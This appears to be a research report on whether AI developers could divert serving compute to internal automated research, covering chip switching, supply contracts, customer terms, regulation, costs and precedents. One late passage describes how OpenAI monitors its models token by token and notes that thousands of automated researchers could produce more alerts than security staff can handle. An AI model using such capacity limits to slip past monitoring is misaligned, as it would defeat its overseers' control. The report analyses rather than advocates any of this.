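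Those gains come from adding chips, so they don't show how much work each borrowed chip lost through interruptions. A better indication is Gao and colleagues' finding that loading models and restarting software could take more than 20% of total training time in systems that repeatedly gain and lose chips.

Borrowed chips can also sit idle while the fixed cluster updates the weights, because they may have no attempts to generate. Language-model systems reduce this problem by starting to train on the early attempts while slower ones continue. *Spotlight* (2026) found that this doesn't work for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their attempts all finish at about the same time, so the borrowed GPUs have nothing to do during training.

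Gao and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, tested a setup closer to a developer's own serving fleet. They loaded a customer-facing model and a research model onto the same GPUs, gave customers priority, and used the remaining capacity for the research model's rollouts. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of research chips. Customer requests met the response-time targets, which covered all but the slowest 1% of requests.

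The method also had to work over slow links between clusters. Sending all the weights could take up to 145 seconds, even on a fast network. But fewer than 5% of the weights changed at each reinforcement-learning step, so the system sent only the changes, which took less than 20 seconds on a much slower 20-gigabit link. This is why rollouts can run far from the training cluster even though training itself can't easily spread across the same distance.

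How far an interruption sets work back depends on how much of the progress is kept. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. In one four-hour run per method on a single server, pausing work on the borrowed GPUs and resuming it later produced 22% more output per unit of GPU time than cancelling it and starting again.

They also replayed a week of requests to 1,100 GPUs serving rarely used models. Other work could have used up to 38% of the GPU time if the customer-facing model took five seconds to return, but less than 8% if it took four minutes. The 38% is an upper limit because it depends on other work always being available and leaves out the difficulty of finding groups of chips that are idle together. It is also a poor guide to a developer's most popular models, which have far fewer quiet periods.

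A developer that stopped serving customers would avoid most of these losses because it would never have to return the chips to serving. Scale is the larger uncertainty. Gao and colleagues used at most 64 serving GPUs and models of up to 32 billion weights, while OpenAI's estimated fleet is more than 10,000 times larger and frontier models are probably much bigger. At that size, coordinating weight updates and dealing with broken machines could take a larger share of the time.

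### How long a switch would take

Operators begin a switch by refusing new requests and letting those in progress finish. Most chat replies end within seconds or minutes, but a coding agent can work for hours, so operators would have to cancel such tasks or save their state. The system built by Shi and colleagues closes a model to new requests before releasing its memory, and puts an interrupted request back in the queue before cancelling it, so that no request is lost.

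The next step is to load the research model. A developer that uses a model it already serves can skip this step and just send the model different requests. Otherwise, loading takes seconds or minutes on each server. Shi and colleagues restarted GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, across eight GPUs in about four seconds when its weights were already in the server's main memory. A cold start took more than four minutes.

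An unreleased model must first reach every site. A one-terabyte model takes 40 seconds to cross a 200-gigabit link, and each server that receives it can pass it on. If the number of copies doubles every 40 seconds, 10,000 servers could have the model in just under ten minutes. Congestion and faults would lengthen this, perhaps to an hour or more. Storing the weights at more sites also gives thieves more places to steal them from, and a security review could take longer than the transfer.

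Setting up the software takes little time if the research model already runs on the same type of chip. Gao and colleagues observe that research and serving teams often work on the same inference software. Moving to a new type of chip takes longer, probably weeks for a large model with an unusual design, because engineers have to adapt the model's code, check that its outputs are correct and find out why some operations are slow. Anthropic may have done much of this work in advance, since it already uses three families of chips and describes its compute as one shared resource.

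Automated researchers also need somewhere to run their code. Developers use sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit what the code can reach. Customers' coding agents often run code on the customers' own machines, so a developer that stops serving those customers frees up its AI chips but doesn't gain the use of their machines. An eight-GPU H100 server typically has around 100 CPU cores. If 100 agents each kept two cores busy half the time, they would use all of them.

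Chip makers expect demand for CPUs to grow. Google doubled the number of CPU hosts per server in the TPU 8i, and SpaceXAI plans to use Nvidia's new CPUs for agents' code execution and tool use. A developer could rent extra CPUs from a cloud company within hours or days if they were available, while buying and installing them would take weeks or months. Research agents also need access to stored code, datasets and saved models, and reading large datasets from a distant site could leave expensive chips idle.

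Inference work could therefore start quickly and expand as supporting equipment became available. Small training experiments might follow within days, once staff had installed training software and connected the servers to the company's research scheduler. How soon large experiments could start depends on the site's network. If it already has fast links between all the chips, engineers would need to reconfigure the cluster and find faulty components, which could take days or weeks. Otherwise, workers would have to install switches and cables, and a developer might get more research done by leaving those chips on inference.

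## Do the contracts let a developer stop serving customers?

The contracts mostly let a developer stop serving customers. Anthropic's supply contracts fix how much it must pay for computing capacity, but no reported term stops it from using that capacity for research instead of customers. Anthropic can also lower most customers' usage limits at once, and its standard terms let it end service with a month's notice. Anthropic would find it harder to drop customers who have reserved capacity, government agencies, and businesses that buy its models through a cloud company.

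### Who controls the chips

Google, Meta and SpaceX own large numbers of chips and allot them to their AI labs, so they could move a lab's chips from serving customers to research without asking a supplier. They have less freedom with capacity they rent to others. In a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes using its data centres for its own models, such as Grok 5, while renting selected capacity to outside customers. One of those customers is Anthropic, which also has a contract for Google's capacity that runs until 2033. DeepMind could therefore take chips that serve its own users far more easily than chips rented to Anthropic.

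OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, while the leases it had signed but not yet started came to $321.4 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). But a tenant can decide what to run on the chips it rents. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes software that Anthropic built to distribute work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, which fits its practice of pooling compute.

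In 2025, Anthropic was moving rented chips between customers and research every day. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that most of the chips in Project Rainier, the data centres Amazon built for Anthropic, ran inference. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evenings and paused those runs during the day when inference demand rose.

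Epoch AI warns that developers may have less control over the chips when a cloud company sells their models. For example, a business can buy Claude through its Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account, and the cloud company bills the business and keeps a fee.

Epoch AI used reported payments to estimate how much of Anthropic's compute these sales used. Anthropic paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from these sales. The cloud companies reportedly received about half the gross margin, which would be 20% to 40% of the revenue if the margin was 40% to 80%. Epoch AI concludes that the sales came to roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue, and used about 10% of its total compute.

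Anthropic would have gained less from ending service if it could not take back the 10% of its compute used for cloud companies' sales. Serving customers took about 40% of its compute in 2025, so cutting them all off would have raised R&D's share from 60% to 100%, a factor of 1.67. Without that 10%, R&D's share would have reached only 90%, a factor of 1.5.

Sales through cloud companies rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reported. The share of compute outside Anthropic's control may have grown less, because a cloud company can bill for a service that Anthropic itself runs.

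Before 2026, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, paid for the compute and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity could add as much as 25% to OpenAI's own fleet. Based on its median estimate of that fleet at the end of 2025, that would be up to 435,000 H100e. The companies renegotiated their terms in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives any of this revenue. Since OpenAI doesn't pay for these chips either, they should not count as serving compute that it could divert.

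### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

The table lists the main supply contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Tom's Hardware. The Google figure is the higher minimum from the November amendment, which Sean (2026) gives in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent for TPUs | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 | Only on default |
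| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a material breach and doesn't remedy it |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't remedy it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | If Microsoft doesn't remedy a material breach, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
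| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a site in time; otherwise only if Lambda breaches the contract or misses delivery milestones |

Press reports give very different totals for these commitments because they draw on different drafts and count different things. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, used a confidential draft from before the public filing. About 80% of the $518 billion in that draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The November amendment puts the total at $895.4 billion. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, this excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed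 commitment.

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay commitments, which set a minimum payment whether or not the buyer uses the capacity. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, if Anthropic has spent less than $110 billion by the end of its contract with Amazon, it must pay Amazon the difference.

Anthropic meets a minimum of this kind by spending enough, so an hour of chip time should count equally whether it is used to serve customers or to run an automated researcher. Anthropic could stop serving customers and still meet the commitment by using the same capacity for research. Leaving the chips idle would not save much money, so a company with such a contract that dropped its customers would have a strong reason to use the chips itself.

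Much of the capacity in these contracts doesn't exist yet, and Sean notes that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver it. Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay its suppliers for the first year without any revenue, before counting wages and other costs.

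### Suppliers that could take the chips back

Either side can end SpaceXAI's contract, a risk that the other contracts mostly don't carry. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a price of $1.25 billion a month in May 2026. After several changes, the price will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that if either side gave notice as soon as the initial periods ended, the agreements would end in late April and late June 2027.

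Anthropic could use this right to cut its costs after dropping customers. But SpaceX develops competing models, so it could take the chips back if it thought Anthropic's research was pulling ahead. The arrangement would end by mid-2027, according to an unconfirmed November summary of a meeting with analysts. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. Infobae found no report that either side had given notice.

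SpaceXAI's chips may also be less useful for research than their number implies. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests SpaceX may have rented out Colossus 1 because its mixture of GPU types made it inefficient for training. Automated researchers could still run on it, since each copy needs only a small group of matching chips.

Anthropic must also keep paying for its Broadcom chips to keep using them. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which a new company will borrow money, buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom will cover the difference. This protects the lenders, but Anthropic would lose the chips if the owner sold them.

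Another agreement with Broadcom directly penalises low revenue. Anthropic can pay some of its lease costs by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, but if Anthropic misses the agreement's revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. The agreement doesn't forbid Anthropic from withdrawing service, but doing so would make borrowing more expensive just as the company lost its income from customers.

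Anthropic's suppliers and public shareholders couldn't easily vote down a decision to stop serving customers. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has no seat on the board, Mint reports. The co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to protect its public mission, elects four of the seven directors. But the board could stop the managers. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. They could use that duty to argue for or against withdrawing service.

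Less is known about OpenAI's contracts, because its prospectus remains confidential. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) lists a five-year, $300 billion agreement with Oracle and deals for six gigawatts of capacity with AMD and ten with Nvidia. Those figures don't show whether OpenAI could leave the deals early or how they limit its use of the chips. OpenAI depended heavily on one supplier in 2025. About 81% of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a financial statement reported in the press.

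### What customers have been promised

Most of Anthropic's customers have no long-term claim on its compute. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of these customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms let it end an agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's consumer terms at the time let it discontinue its services if it gave advance notice and refunded anything customers had prepaid but not used. Large customers often negotiate separate contracts, which may give them stronger rights.

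Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given period, let a developer reduce service without ending anyone's contract. Anthropic's documentation describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed amounts. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, it raised the input limit for Opus models on its largest standard tier from 2 million to 10 million tokens a minute, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. It also doubled the output limit to 800,000.

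Restoring the old limits would therefore cut that tier's input limit by 80% and its output limit by half. It would free a smaller share of the chips, because customers who use less than the old limits would be unaffected. To free more, Anthropic would have to set the limits below what most customers use.

Some customers pay for a promise of reliable service. OpenAI's Scale Tier, for example, offered business customers a fixed amount of processing capacity and 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. Cloud companies also sell reserved capacity, often for one to six months or longer.

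If a provider misses its uptime target, it usually owes the customer a service credit, which is a discount on the bill. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 a month and its contract gives a 10% credit for a short outage. The customer would receive a $10,000 credit, even if the outage cost its business much more. Many of these contracts make the credit the customer's only remedy for an outage.

Those clauses are about accidental failures, so they might not cover a developer that deliberately stopped serving a customer during a fixed term. The customer could treat that as a breach of the whole agreement and sue for its losses. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 generally limited liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, although courts don't always enforce such limits when a company breaks a contract on purpose. A court would be more likely to award money than to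 order the developer to keep answering requests.

Fixed-term contracts still cover only a small part of Anthropic's business. The company has been offering lower prices to customers who sign non-cancellable, multi-year agreements with a minimum spend. At the end of June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services they had not yet received (known as remaining performance obligations). That was less than the company's $11.6 billion in revenue for the April to June quarter alone.

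Developers also promise notice before they retire a model. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days for publicly released models, so customers can test a replacement. The policy wouldn't prevent Anthropic from lowering the old model's rate limits during that time. And retiring a model frees few chips if its users move to a newer one.

Government contracts can be harder to leave. Under the standard US federal terms for commercial purchases, the government can end a contract for its own convenience, but the supplier has no matching right. The supplier must also keep working during a dispute. It is unclear how much these terms affect Anthropic, because the government designated the company a supply chain risk in February 2026 and the two have been in court over the designation since.

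### What a developer could cut, and how soon

The table shows how much notice a developer would need for each kind of service, using Anthropic's standard terms where they are known.

| When | What it could cut | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Free access, and paid use above lower rate limits | Few customers have a right to a minimum amount |
| In about a month | Direct customers on standard terms | 30 days' notice, and refunds for prepaid service |
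| In about two months | Individual models | Notice before retirement |
| Only by agreement or breach | Reserved capacity, fixed-term contracts and many government contracts | Credits, damages or an agreed settlement |
| Only if the cloud company cooperates | Models that a cloud company runs for its own customers | The developer may not control the chips |

By a rough calculation, free access took at most 7% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 and paying customers took at most 27%, which left about 66% for R&D. Anthropic could end free access immediately, which would raise R&D's share to 73%, an increase of about a tenth.

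Suppose compute for paying customers was divided in the same proportions as revenue, with 48% used for sales through cloud companies. Direct customers would then use about 14% of Anthropic's total compute. If all of them were on standard terms, cutting them off after a month would raise R&D's share of total compute to 87%, almost a third more than before. Anthropic would need the cloud companies' cooperation to get the remaining 13% and reach the full increase of about one half.

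The calculation overstates how much compute Anthropic could get within a month, because some direct customers have fixed-term contracts. It may also leave out some compute, since Anthropic might control the chips behind some of its cloud sales. Splitting compute by revenue is only a guess, because a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee can use far more compute per dollar than a business that pays per token.

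### Laws on using models internally

No AI law in force in California, New York or the European Union limits how much compute a developer can give to internal research. Some rules require developers to assess or report the risks of using powerful models inside the company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most direct requirements. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally escapes human oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.

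Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the law doesn't require them to state how many chips the company uses internally or how many automated researchers it runs. A developer could therefore move its whole serving fleet to research between two summaries without having to announce the move. If it used a more dangerous model or weakened its safeguards at the same time, it might need to revise its risk assessment.

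New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The deadline applies only after an incident, so a large increase in internal use would not trigger it.

The EU's AI Act mainly applies to models that a company makes available on the European market. Its introductory text excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as the model isn't essential to a product or service for others and its use doesn't affect people's rights. An automated researcher that the developer never released might therefore fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. This is less clear if the developer also uses the model to improve products it sells in Europe.

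Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models that reaches the market. The report includes how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This could reveal that a company uses a released model for a great deal of internal research, but a developer that kept its best research model private would have less to report.

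Financial reporting might reveal a switch to internal research even if disclosures under AI law don't. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so it must now publish quarterly accounts. US law also requires listed companies to report certain major events, such as the end of a material contract outside their ordinary business, within four business days. Moving chips from customers to research isn't one of those events in itself. Customers would notice a sudden withdrawal at once, but outsiders might learn of a slow diversion only from the accounts, which could appear more than four months after it began.

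## What would withdrawal cost, and when have developers moved capacity before?

If Anthropic had stopped serving all its customers in the third quarter of 2026, it would have lost about $5.7 billion of revenue a month. It had enough cash to absorb the loss for a while, but a month's revenue pays for far more computing than the chips serving those customers provide in a month. A developer seeking profit would therefore drop its customers only if it expected a very valuable research result soon and couldn't rent the extra chips. In known cases, developers have mostly moved capacity from research to customers.

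### The revenue lost

Anthropic's revenue was $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $16.956 billion in the third, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The table shows what a month of withdrawal would cost at different revenue rates. The last column gives the cost if Anthropic took back a quarter of its serving compute and lost a quarter of its revenue.

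| Revenue rate | Full withdrawal | One-quarter withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $2.7 billion a month | $0.7 billion a month |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $3.9 billion a month | $1.0 billion a month |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion a month | $1.4 billion a month |

Anthropic could withdraw a quarter of its customer-serving compute much more cheaply by starting with free users. If free access took as much compute as the highest estimate for the first half of the year, ending it would supply about 85% of the chips needed. The rest would come from about 5% of the compute serving paying customers, which would cost less than $0.3 billion a month at the third-quarter rate. If compute were divided as it was in the first half, withdrawing a quarter would increase R&D compute by only about 13%, and a full withdrawal would increase it by about half.

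If Anthropic moved all its serving chips to research, it would lose the revenue from customers but still pay for the chips. It therefore wouldn't save its serving costs, which took 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. It could save the fees it pays to cloud companies and some of its marketing budget. Together these took about 19% of revenue, judging by figures in Tom's Hardware, so a full withdrawal would cost it a net $4.6 billion to $5.7 billion a month.

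Moving chips from serving customers to research would now give up much more revenue than it would have in early 2025. In the first half of 2025, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving paying customers brought in about $1.14. A year later, it brought in $6.84. Revenue per dollar spent on all compute, including research, rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought a lot of expensive short-term capacity. Dropping customers would have cost Anthropic little in early 2025, when its models were also less able to do research on their own.

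Anthropic could survive a long interruption. At the end of June it had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. At the end of September it still held $131.8 billion. Its November stock market listing raised about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and The Tech Portal reports another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to chip and cloud companies. That makes about $237 billion, minus whatever the company has spent since September. Three months without customers would cost up to $17 billion, or 7% of that total.

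The fixed commitments limit how long this could go on. The $69.8 billion due within twelve months is part of $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Other costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding a large non-cash charge for donations. If those costs stayed level and the later commitments fell due evenly, the $237 billion would last about two years without revenue.

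### Costs that last after service resumes

Customers who leave during an interruption may not return. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue never came back after a three-month withdrawal, the company would lose as much revenue over the next 15 months as it had during the withdrawal, even without growth. Growth would make the loss larger. Rijo notes that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much. A customer lost in 2026 could otherwise have been spending several times its current amount by 2027.

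Much of the lost revenue could come from a few customers deciding to leave. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Large customers can usually afford to keep a second supplier, and a business that has built its own product on Claude would have good reason to find one after a sudden cut-off.

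The next data centres depend on outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers plan projects costing far more than their current profits, but concludes that financing is unlikely to be Anthropic's first constraint. That conclusion might not hold for a company with no sales. Rating agencies already placed Anthropic's bonds one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi, and Cape Fear Advisors found that a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt. That company's lenders rely partly on Anthropic's rent, so if Anthropic stopped selling, they would probably want better terms before lending for more chips.

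Shareholders react to much smaller disappointments than a withdrawal. When Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, some investors advised it to list at a value of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion instead of the $2 trillion discussed earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. They also cited unsettled markets and political opposition to data centres. At a value of $1.5 trillion, a 10% fall in the share price would erase $150 billion, more than two years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Shareholders would bear the loss first, but a lower share price would also make it harder for the company to raise money and pay staff with new shares. The price could instead rise if investors believed that the research would succeed.

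Rivals would gain customers, and the revenue would help them buy chips. But a rival short of chips couldn't take every customer that Anthropic dropped. Demand exceeded supply across the industry in 2026, so some customers would have had to wait, and some of those might have returned. AI companies also compete for investors on computing capacity. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI has promoted its lead over Anthropic in investor presentations.

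### When withdrawal would pay

A developer that wants to maximise its profits would withdraw service if

E[V] > M + D

where V is the value to the developer of getting a research result earlier, M is the revenue it loses minus the costs it avoids, and D is the lasting damage. E[V] is the average of V over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it includes the chance that the research fails.

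If Anthropic withdrew all service for three months at its third-quarter revenue rate, M would be about $14 billion. If R&D compute and research speed both rose by half, the company would do four and a half months of research in three. Getting the result a month and a half sooner would have to be worth $14 billion, or more than $9 billion per month gained, before counting any lasting damage. If research sped up by only a quarter, that figure would double to more than $18 billion per month gained. Adding $10 billion of lasting damage would raise it to about $32 billion per month gained.

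Withdrawal is also worthwhile only if the developer can't get the same compute for less. In the first half of 2026, a full withdrawal would have cost Anthropic more than five times what it spent on the chips serving paying customers, even after savings on fees and marketing. Renting the same number of extra chips would have been cheaper unless the price was more than five times the usual one. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term rentals in the third quarter show that some extra capacity was available. Withdrawal makes most sense when a developer needs more chips than it can rent at once.

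More efficient models can also free capacity. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of a lower price and better efficiency, and that it achieved this without lowering its margins. If the margin stayed the same, the cost of serving each task also fell by about 40%. Anthropic could then have given the freed chips to research without turning customers away, as long as demand didn't grow to fill them.

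High demand makes serving customers more attractive because every available chip can earn money immediately, and that money can pay for research. At the first-half rate, a month of revenue from paying customers would have covered the cost of the chips that served them for nearly seven months. But Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so additional chips bought with today's revenue may not arrive for more than a year. A developer that expects an important research result in three years should usually keep its customers and buy more chips, but those chips would arrive too late for a developer that expects the result in three months.

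A race can make withdrawal worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. If a rival might reach the result first, the developer could lose much of its future business by delaying, so V includes the loss it avoids as well as the profit it hopes to make. D may also shrink, because customers might leave anyway if the rival succeeds. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A company that believed this would value speed highly.

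A cash reserve lets a developer act on its own judgement of what the research is worth. Without one, a three-month withdrawal could bankrupt the company before the research brought any return, or lenders could block the plan by refusing credit. According to thezvi, Anthropic had used $9.4 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June 2026. A three-month withdrawal would cost more than that $9.4 billion, but the company could fund it without raising or borrowing more.

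Managers' belief that withdrawal could win a decisive lead has the largest effect on the decision. Suppose they thought such a lead would add $2 trillion to their company's value, about what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. If three months of withdrawal raised their chance of getting it by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $20 billion. That exceeds the lost revenue, but not by enough to cover much lasting damage. Nobody can check a one-point change in such a probability, so two boards with identical finances could reach opposite decisions.

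Anthropic has given some evidence on both sides. In its November filing, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, Rijo reports. After the listing, though, Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and deployment for as long as safety required and would not give in to business pressure. To keep that promise, Anthropic would have to reject some sudden expansions of research even when they looked profitable.

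### Capacity that has moved

OpenAI has taken computing capacity from research to keep a popular product running. In March 2025 its new image generator drew so many users that Altman announced temporary rate limits and said the company's GPUs were "melting". He delayed the free version and then warned that other releases would be late. He later told Bloomberg that OpenAI had borrowed capacity from research to cope. He didn't say how much or for how long, so the episode shows that capacity can be moved at short notice but not how much can practically be moved.

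In the largest known shift, SpaceXAI rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, and Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits. Parekh, in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, links the deal to a compute shortage that was holding back Anthropic's sales. Anthropic pools its chips, so some of the new capacity may have gone to research. Still, the deal shows that a developer can give up a whole data centre if another company values it more. For the same reason, a company short of cash might rent out chips it could have used for a long research project.

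Anthropic's evening training runs on Amazon's chips are the closest known precedent for moving chips from serving customers to research, but the runs used capacity that customers didn't need at the time.

OpenAI removed the daily cap on text messages for free users on 6 August 2026 but cut the image cap from up to five a day to two or three, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI повернула ліміти використання ChatGPT*. On 25 August it restored a five-hour limit on the coding agent Codex for Plus subscribers, after several weeks with only a weekly limit. OpenAI's head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, said the shorter limit spreads the load more evenly. His other reason, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT Plus, torna il limite di 5 ore su Codex*, was that some subscribers had used up a week's allowance very quickly without realising it.

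In September OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200-a-month Pro plan so that its services would keep working for everyone. It reopened the plan on 30 September with half the previous token allowance, according to dawn.fi's *OpenAI raivostutti maksavat asiakkaansa* (2026). OpenAI justified the smaller allowance by saying that its newer models needed far fewer tokens for the same work. Limits like these can free chips quickly, but OpenAI's stated reasons suggest it was sharing scarce capacity among customers, and it did not link the limits to research.

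### The training pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes a company statement that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026.

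A pause like this might free research chips for customers. If it had idled a tenth of OpenAI's fleet, and half the fleet was already serving customers, moving the idle chips would have increased serving capacity by a fifth. Neither company has said it did this, and the changes to OpenAI's limits don't show whether OpenAI did. A temporary surplus of chips could explain why OpenAI lifted the cap on free text messages in early August, and returning those chips to research could explain why it reimposed the Codex limit a week after announcing the pause. But OpenAI tightened image limits at about the same time as it relaxed text limits, and rising demand could explain the later restrictions just as well.

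OpenAI also had other uses for the chips. During the pause, it continued smaller training runs and evaluations and gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). *Time* likewise reported a shift of resources towards safety in Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Two weeks may also be too short to justify preparing a training cluster for customers, especially if its software and security settings differ from those of the serving fleet. Idle training capacity could have reached customers more easily at Anthropic, which pools its chips, but the prospectus doesn't give enough detail to tell.

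The pause is more useful as evidence about running automated researchers. OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each task before letting it resume, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. An automated researcher needs to execute code all day, so a developer could load one onto its serving fleet within hours and still have to wait weeks for its security staff to approve the work.

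Monitoring also takes compute. OpenAI checks its models' activity as they generate each token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. It estimates that this adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors. With the same monitoring on every automated researcher, a fleet could run only about 83% as many as it could without it. Staff must also pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, and thousands of new automated researchers could produce more alerts than a small security team could handle in that time.

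### What outsiders would see

Outsiders can observe service quality, but most of the signs of a shift to research have ordinary explanations too.

| Sign | What a shift to research would cause | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Lower allowances, refusals or closed subscription plans | Rising demand, or a few very heavy users |
| Latency | Longer waits and slower answers, especially at quiet hours | A popular launch, a fault or a larger model |
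| Retired models | Several withdrawals without replacements | Ordinary replacement of old models |
| Quarterly accounts | Lower cost of revenue, higher R&D spending and weak sales | More efficient models or less demand |

Slow service at quiet hours would be stronger evidence of withdrawal than slow service at peak hours, because a developer with normal spare capacity should be able to answer quickly at night. A developer can take chips from customers without refusing any requests. It can process more requests in each batch, which makes every answer slower, or send easy questions to a smaller model. Regular tests of speed and answer quality could detect this even if the published limits stayed the same.

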